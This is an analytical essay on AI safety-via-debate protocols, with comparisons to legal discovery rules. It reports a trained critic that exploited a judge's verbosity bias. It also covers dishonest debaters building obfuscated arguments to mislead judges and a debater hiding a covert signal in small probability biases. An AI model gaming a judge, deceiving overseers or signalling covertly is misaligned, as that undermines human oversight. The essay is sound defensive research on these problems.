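*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics questions. Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop this. They found no fix for what they call an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find the few flawed ones. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

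A debater can build one as follows:

1. Start with the false answer, *F*.
2. Choose a related claim, *A*, that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that seems about 50 percent likely to be true.
3. Argue that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true then *F* is true.
4. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, with a new claim each time.

In formal logic, exactly one of the two claims in step 3 is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Neither debater knows whether *A* is true, so neither knows which claim to attack. There are four claims after the next round and 1,024 after ten, with only one false claim each time, and every claim is equally likely to be the false one.

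The honest debater can say only that an obfuscated argument must contain a mistake somewhere. This does not help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Accepting such vague objections makes long honest arguments lose, but requiring debaters to identify the exact faulty step lets obfuscated arguments win.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater gives that proof. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could say which could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder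 than testing whether a number is prime. They found it harder to tell the physics arguments apart from honest ones.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument in a debate only if it is small enough that the opponent would have found any flaw, or sturdy enough that it would take many flaws to break it. These arguments cover a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE, because real debaters have limited computing power.

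The evidence comes from small experiments on questions chosen to be tricky. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem when people debated questions about short stories. But the stories averaged about 28,000 characters, short enough for a debater who suspected a mistake to reread the whole story. The result is weak evidence about questions on which debaters cannot check everything.

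### A short transcript with a long argument behind it

A length limit does not prevent an obfuscated argument, because most of the argument never appears in the debate. Suppose the bridge's defender instead uses its 1,000 words to split the disputed claim into two 25-word claims each round, and the opponent chooses one to dispute. After 20 rounds, the full argument has 2^20 final steps, or about a million, and the judge has read only one path through them.

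| | A list of 40 claims | A claim split 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Words the defender writes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps the conclusion depends on | 40 | 1,048,576 |
| An opponent who knows where the flaw is | Finds it | Finds it |
| An opponent who guesses | Finds it 25% of the time | Finds it about once in a million debates |

The prime number debate also uses repeated splitting, which works well because Bob knows which half is wrong. If he has to guess, the debate will almost certainly end at a true step, and the judge will find that step correct and rule for the wrong side.

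To prevent this, a designer has to limit the size of the argument as well as the transcript. If the defender may split its claim only five times, the argument has 32 steps, and the opponent may be able to check them all. But then the judge cannot settle questions whose honest argument needs more than 32 steps. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, instead changes who has to do the checking.

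### Limits in the first experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a very tight limit. Two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

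In those debates the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could change its claim, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it, accuracy fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Making the liar commit to one claim raised accuracy more than two extra pixels did. A designer could therefore gain more by requiring each debater to state its position precisely before the argument starts than by raising the length limit.

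Michael and colleagues hired 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to hold written debates on questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, roughly 130 words, of which 250 could be quotations that the software had verified. The researchers chose these limits after a pilot in which debaters did not always use up longer limits and sometimes could not make a complete argument within shorter ones. The quotation limit also stopped debaters from showing the judge the whole story.

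The judge decided when to stop, and extra turns cost the judge points. The score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 90 percent sure and expects another round to raise that to 92 percent gains about 0.07 points on average and pays 0.05, so asking is worthwhile. The researchers did not charge the debaters, because one who expected to lose could then have saved points by losing quickly.

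The judges were right in 84 percent of the debates, compared with 74 percent of the sessions in which they heard one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. But in a third of the debates the judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that persuaded them. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations. They also suspect that the effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, in addition to the 0.05-point penalty.

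When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate did no better than a single expert, scoring 78 percent against the expert's 80 percent. The length limit did not hold the debaters back, since each pair used about a quarter of its quotation allowance per round and repeated many of the quotations.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that AI debate helped judges who could not see the evidence, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that it had weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model the question directly when the judge could see everything. Part of the benefit to judges who could not see the evidence probably came from debaters showing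 them facts they lacked. A limit on quotations matters much more for these judges than for judges who already have the evidence.

### Critics that win by writing more

The debaters in all of those experiments had not been trained to win under the rules being tested. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. In each debate, the model wrote a solution and a second copy of it wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times independently, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

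In early runs without a limit on the critiques, the critic's output grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to favor longer text. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default when developers train debaters without restricting them. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits stopped the critic from exploiting the bias.

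With the limits in place, debate reached a best accuracy of 74.7 percent on new problems, compared with 72.6 percent for training with the same judge and no critic. Training on the correct answers, which is possible only when someone knows them, reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap. More importantly, accuracy without a critic later fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, while accuracy with debate held up. Some of that stability may have come from slower training, because debate used a learning rate four times lower.

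The limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the original solution, so the model could have written a very long solution and left the critic 150 words to attack it, as in the example of the forty claims. This did not spoil the results, perhaps because the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and mathematics problems have definite answers. A designer using debate on policy advice or a long research report cannot count on the same result.

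It is less clear whether more rounds help. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a rebuttal round made up for this. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles and found no measurable change in how well the judge did. They did not train their debaters, so rebuttals may matter mainly during training, when the critic would otherwise learn to make objections that nobody can answer.

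Their other findings suggest that the judge's behavior matters more than the length of the debate. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections as if they were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but allowing a longer debate seems to help little if the judge does not check the arguments.

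### Human judges

Length may mislead human judges as well as AI judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument to exploit a known bias by making it longer, adding jargon, using fallacies, or repeatedly returning to the first facts presented. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

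The rewriting moved the judges' choices toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but its uncertainty range was about −1 to 22 points, so the study does not establish that length alone had an effect. The other three estimates, from 7.1 to 9.2 points, were equally uncertain.

Two features of the study make its result harder to apply to word limits. The longer arguments also contained one more supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. An arbitrary long-winded argument would therefore probably have less effect than the 8.6 points measured.

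Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, a larger difference than any rewriting produced. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side spoke first in the same two throughout, so those two may have been easier. A designer can keep speaking order from skewing the results by running each debate in both orders, which doubles the reading, or by having both sides write their opening statements at the same time, as Michael and colleagues did.

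Only about 30 percent of the judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Warning judges about padding might therefore help a little, but it would be a weak substitute for a length limit.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of human judges. Its experiments included 507 people and accounted for what judges believed before each debate, which separates the debate's effect from prior knowledge. If people and weak AI models respond as differently as the title indicates, a length limit tuned on an AI judge may not suit human ones. The 150 words that worked for Google DeepMind's judge may be too few for a person, who can follow a longer explanation and may need one.

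### When the truth takes longer to explain

A tight limit can favor the dishonest side, because a false statement is often quicker to make than to correct. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own limits, which stopped the critic from saying enough, or from saying it clearly, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge.

Suppose that one in five correct objections to the bridge design needs more than 150 words. A 150-word limit then blocks those objections. The objections that take longest to explain are often about subtle faults, which a weak judge is least likely to notice without help. But removing the limit could be worse. If the critic wins every debate by writing more, the judge rejects sound designs along with unsafe ones.

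The honest side can also need more room when defending a long argument. Barnes and Christiano give two partly completed honest arguments about a physics question. Each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. On individual steps, the largest disagreement was between an honest debater who was almost certain and an opponent who put the probability at 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

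Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by showing that a question cannot be settled within the length limit. In a board game limited to 100 moves, for example, Alice can claim that the game will take longer and then play to delay the end. If Bob wins within 100 moves, she was wrong. A judge of written debates could similarly reward a debater for showing that the correct answer depends on an explanation too long to give. Debaters might, however, learn to claim that no question can be settled within the limit. A designer would notice if they did this constantly but might miss occasional unjustified claims.

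The length limit could also be a default that the judge can raise. The federal caps on interrogatories and depositions work this way, and the Michael experiment let judges add rounds at a penalty to their score. A debater asking for more words would have to say what it would use them to explain. An honest debater could then get enough space to explain a subtle fault without every debate becoming longer. The request would need a limit too, because a debater could use it to argue its case.

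A designer can test a limit on questions with known answers by running the same debates at, say, 50, 150 and 500 words and comparing the judge's overall accuracy. Recording how often each side uses its full allowance is also useful. If honest debaters hit the limit much more often than dishonest ones, the limit is probably too tight.

### How far discovery limits resemble word limits

Irving and his co-authors suggested that designers of AI debate could learn from studying when legal arguments reach the truth. Discovery is an awkward model for length limits, because proportionality limits how much information a party can get from its opponent, while a word limit restricts how much a debater can say.

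Courts also cap the length of lawyers' briefs and the hours each side has at trial, and Utah's courts require four-page statements in discovery disputes. These caps are much closer to a word limit, since each side has to choose its best points under the same cap. The 0.05-point penalty for a judge who asks for another round is the part of the debate experiments that most resembles proportionality, because the judge has to weigh the value of more information against the lost points.

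Unlike a debater, who chooses what to say, a litigant also has to hand over documents it would rather keep. Much of the law described earlier, including withholding statements, motions to compel and mandatory disclosure, exists because one side holds evidence the other cannot see. Debaters are usually copies of the same system, so each knows roughly what the other knows. Michael and colleagues make the similar point that a better lawyer or more money gives one side of a lawsuit an advantage, while two copies of one model would have no such advantage over each other.

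Two proposals in AI debate resemble discovery more closely than a word limit does. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which they expect would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute. Barnes and Christiano let a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement, much as a lawyer questions a witness in a deposition. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit.

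Some lessons from discovery still apply. A debater can pack 40 claims into 1,000 words, much as lawyers pack several questions into one interrogatory. A debate could limit claims as well as words, as the federal rule counts subparts, but debaters would then dispute what counts as one claim. The finding that a proportional cut leaves important emails as diluted as before also applies to debate. In the bridge example, the opponent could answer a quarter of the claims at any word limit.

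Length limits are easier to enforce in an AI debate than rules against document dumps are in discovery. Software can count the words in every debate and reduce the reward accordingly, without anyone having to file a motion or prove intent.

The remedy that worked best against burying fails against obfuscated arguments. In *Collins & Aikman*, Scheindlin could order the SEC to hand over the folders it had already sorted. A company that buries a memo often knows where it is, or could find it more cheaply than its opponent. The debater who builds an obfuscated argument does not know which step is false, so an order to point it out would achieve nothing. An obfuscated argument would even pass the equal-burden test for interrogatories, because the flaw is equally hard for both debaters to find.

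## Allocating the cost of checking in an AI debate

The work of checking a long or tangled argument can fall to the debater who makes it, the opponent, or the judge. The debater can check every step before presenting the argument, as a company does when it reads its email and sends only what answers the request. The opponent can search the argument for a flaw, as the engineer's lawyers would have to search 500,000 emails for the decisive 20. The judge could also read everything, but a magistrate judge seldom has time for that, and a person supervising a powerful AI system wouldn't either.

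In Irving and colleagues' original design, the opponent does most of the checking. It has to identify which part of the debater's claim is false, which it cannot do against an obfuscated argument because neither side knows where the flaw is. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which moves this work to the debater. The debater writes out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent may object to one of them. To defend a large change to a program, a debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which is most of the work that debate was supposed to avoid.

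### How prover-estimator debate works

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a compromise called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, correct an error in the original main theorem and set out these steps:

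1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each one.
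4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. A rule agreed in advance, such as "most of them must be true", turns the result into a verdict on the claim. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
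6. In the last round a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the prover gains or loses by the gap between that judgment and the estimator's probability.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes grow each round by a factor ρ, which measures how much small errors about subclaims can change the verdict on the claim. An argument is ρ-stable if

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ ρ × largest error on any subclaim

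Suppose 20 of 30 studies support a drug, and a prover says that most do. Overturning that majority requires discrediting five of the 20. An estimator can do this by doubting each of the 20 by 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4. With one split, the stakes are 1/16 of a point for the first answer, 1/4 of a point for the verdict and 1 point for the human judgment.

The table gives the prover's average reward in this example and in the bridge example, where the conclusion depends on all 40 claims. The numbers are invented, and the stakes are the same throughout.

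| Situation | First answer | Verdict | Human judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, and the estimator says so | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Drug works, and the estimator denies it to the end | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Drug works, and the estimator denies it but is truthful about the studies | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bridge is unsafe, and the prover hides one false claim among 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
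| Bridge is safe, and the estimator says one of the 40 claims is false | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An estimator that lies about the drug loses four times as much as an honest one. If it keeps lying, it has to give each favorable study a 75 percent chance of being flawed, and the prover picks one that a person then finds sound. If it starts telling the truth about the studies, its new probabilities contradict its first answer.

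In the unsafe bridge case, the estimator can't identify the false claim, but it doesn't need to. It gives each of the 40 claims a 97.5 percent chance of being true, since exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one. If the prover picks a claim and argues that this estimate is too low, it gains 0.025 in 39 cases out of 40 and loses 0.975 in the other, for an average of zero. It would have earned 0.0625 by admitting that the bridge was unsafe.

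### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, whose subclaims it can answer, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where *d* is the number of splits. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's reward low, averaged over many questions, even if the argument is unstable. The estimator's computation is at most of the order of

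q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, *n* is the length of the question and *η* is the margin of error. Each step may call on the prover's own abilities. This is the sense in which the honest side needs only effort comparable to its opponent's.

The result holds only if each split has few subclaims. The part of the formula that depends on *q* is about 1,500 for three subclaims, 11 billion for ten and more than 10^28 for the 30 studies. The formula is a worst-case bound, and the estimator in the bridge example only had to divide one by 40. The proof's method for constructing the estimator also can't be run in practice because it needs the correct answers at every step, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

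The last row of the table shows why stability matters. The bridge is safe and every claim is true, but the estimator loses only 0.025 for lying and would lose 0.0625 for telling the truth. A designer could remove the incentive to lie by setting ρ to 40, the correct value when all 40 claims must hold. The honest prover's guaranteed reward would then fall to 1/1,600 of a point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise during training. The protocol therefore tends to reject correct arguments that depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest using software to check mathematical proofs and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

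### Objections, and one attempt at training

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the original version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where several readers raised problems. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, admired the formal work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. The stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and this protocol excludes both. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that how often such evidence exists is an open question.

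Another reader asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving answered that the two must be similar systems, and that the estimator must be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is much stronger, the guarantee fails. Discovery has a similar problem when a company knows what is in its own files and the requesting party does not.

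Charlie Steiner asked about human judges with a consistent bias, such as rating gloomy claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could choose wording that exploits the bias. Irving called this a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a research plan from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also includes good human input among the conditions for debate to work.

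Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to follow the protocol on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models took the place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its probabilities did not improve steadily. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and training hardly changed its behavior. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

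Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the theory. They also call the failures structural rather than a result of scale, which is harder to accept because they list small models, shallow debates and noisy judging among the likely causes. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities rather than on the protocol's own payoffs, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that small models could not learn the game in this setup, but it gives little evidence about whether the payoffs would work for models that can split a claim sensibly.

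Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) raise a different problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using doubly-efficient debate as their example. The debater reports a probability for each step and does not lose over small inaccuracies, so it can set each probability slightly too high or too low to convey something unrelated to the question. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes looking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which adds work for the judge but not for the debaters.

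### Letting the opponent sample

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues on a subclaim that the opponent picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so the opponent never has to know which subclaim is false.

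If the prover says two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but most do not, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must be wrong. Checking one of them at random therefore has at least a 25 percent chance of exposing the lie. If the prover says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it, so the opponent can reject the argument as too sensitive to error.

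Each further split divides the chance of catching a lie by ρ, so with three splits and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Catching it 95 percent of the time takes up to about 190 debates, each ending in a human judgment. At five minutes per judgment, 190 debates take about 16 hours for one question. Human error is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues treat the person's answer as correct by definition, but if the person is wrong once in a hundred times, an honest prover has an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates.

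Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only consult human judgment and not examine how people reach it. When the best available argument has three splits and a ρ of 4, any method that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 consultations, counting those by both the opponent and the judge. A designer can shift consultations between the two, for example by training the opponent to predict what the judge would say, but cannot eliminate them.

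### How much the judge has to read

A more optimistic result concerns the judge alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits, or single yes-or-no facts, that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step it is, then the claimed result and the two inputs, and checks that one step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge inspects at most

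log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. That is 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. Their own formula gives 43 if the computation takes a trillion steps, which is still very few. They also show that about 20 is the least possible when the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, and that letting the judge inspect bits at random would save almost nothing.

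The judge does little of the work because the debaters do nearly all of it. One writes out a million results and the other checks them. Similarly, two lawyers who had read every document could bring a magistrate judge only the page they disagreed about.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the faulty step. It therefore does not cover obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater cannot find that step. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed mechanical procedure that both debaters know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with debaters who have limited computing power, a judge whose workings are opaque, questions of human value, and real language models.

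The number of bits is a poor measure of a human reader's effort. "This beam will hold in a storm" is one bit, but an engineer might need a day to decide it. People also need background to understand a step taken from the middle of an argument, and they make mistakes. Doubly-efficient debate allows for inconsistent human answers by sampling the disputed step many times. In Holland and colleagues' restatement, the number of samples is 192*d*² log 100, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the argument is. If that measure is 1, the judge needs more than eight million samples. The proof was not designed to keep the constants small, but a debate with few steps to inspect can clearly still require a great deal of human work.

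### Three ways to charge for length and error

A designer can also change debaters' behavior with simple point deductions. In this invented example, a win is worth one point and a loss nothing. The bridge's defender makes 40 claims of 25 words each, one of them false, and loses if the opponent proves one flaw. The opponent does not know which claim is false, so it challenges the claims in random order, using 100 words each time, until the judge upholds a challenge. On average that takes 20.5 challenges, of which 19.5 fail.

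| Rule | Defender pays | Opponent pays on average if it searches | What the opponent does | Words the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 0 | Searches and wins | 3,050 |
| 0.0002 points a word for both sides | 0.20 | 0.41 | Searches and wins | 3,050 |
| 0.0005 points a word for both sides | 0.50 | 1.03 | Gives up | 1,000 |
| 1 point for a claim shown false | 1.00 | 0 | Searches and wins | 3,050 |
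| 0.1 points for each failed challenge | 0 | 1.95 | Gives up | 1,000 |

**A price per word** penalizes the opponent more than the defender, because rebutting a claim takes more words than making it. At the higher price, the judge reads two-thirds less and approves an unsafe bridge. A dishonest debater would respond by making more, shorter claims, or by using the repeated splitting described earlier. Kenton and colleagues have tried a narrower version of this rule that charges a critic only for words beyond a limit, but charging from the first word is still a proposal.

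**A penalty for each claim shown false** looks better because only the defender pays. But it deters lying only if the opponent is likely to find the flaw. If the opponent finds it with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, lying pays on average when

*F* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

The arithmetic is the same as for document dumps. If the opponent has room to challenge only 10 of the 40 claims, *p* is 25 percent and the penalty must exceed 3 points. If the defender splits its claim in two 20 times and the opponent guesses which half to challenge each time, the penalty must exceed a million points.

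A flat penalty for each false claim is only a proposal. If it were large, an honest debater would leave out claims that are probably true, and a dishonest one would make its claims too vague for anyone to prove false. The penalty could instead depend on the debater's confidence. Guan and Hou trained their estimator this way, with a loss equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The loss is 0.81 for a false claim given a 90 percent probability and 0.36 for one given 60 percent. An estimator that always gives 50 percent never has a loss above 0.25, and Guan and Hou's estimator stayed close to 50 percent in the sample debate they print.

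Penalizing failed challenges would discourage critics like the long-winded ones in Kenton and colleagues' early runs. But if a critic loses 0.1 points per failed challenge, searching for a false claim is not worthwhile once the argument has more than 21 claims. A dishonest debater would add true claims, preferably suspicious-looking ones, until the argument passed that number.

Michael and colleagues penalized the judge for extra rounds. Penalizing only the opponent, and only for failed challenges, is a proposal. Someone would also have to decide which challenges had failed, which would take more checking. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. A similar second critic could screen challenges before they reached the judge.

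### Charging the asker or the answerer

Charging the requesting party for discovery discourages requests but invites over-production, and charging the responding party does the reverse. In a debate, the opponent corresponds to the requesting party and the defender to the responding party, and the invented example shows the same pattern. Penalizing the opponent for failed challenges reduces challenges and rewards the defender for adding claims. If the defender instead loses 0.02 points for each claim and the opponent can challenge without penalty, the defender shortens the argument because extra claims give no protection. The opponent then has no reason to stop challenging, and the judge has to read every challenge.

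Charging the answerer would also discourage some honest arguments, as it would lead a company in discovery to withhold doubtful emails. An honest defender whose argument needs 60 claims would lose 1.2 points in charges to win 1 point, so it would not make the argument.

The comparison between litigation and AI debate fails on who can afford to pay, the concern behind Vail's main objection to requester-pays. Two copies of one model can start with equal budgets, and losing a point has the same effect on both. A designer can therefore charge the debater that requests a check without shutting out poorer parties, which is an advantage over a court.

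Equal budgets do not make the two sides' tasks equal, however. Making a claim took 25 words in the example and rebutting it took 100, so equal charges per word favored the defender. A designer again has more freedom than a judge, and could charge the opponent a quarter as much per word. The designer could also give the opponent more training, whereas a judge cannot give the engineer better lawyers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-prepared opponent.

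A score penalty also doesn't compensate the person who read the debater's 40 claims, whereas Lawson's payment reimbursed Spirit for its document review. Penalties can only change how debaters behave in later debates, so a designer has to budget separately for human reading time.

Making the loser pay for both sides' words might work better than any of the three prices. An opponent that is sure there is a flaw could search all 40 claims at the defender's expense, while an opponent that challenged a sound argument would pay for its own failed challenges. Software could apply this rule to every debate. The rule would not help against a claim split 20 times, because the opponent would almost never find the flaw and would usually pay for both sides.
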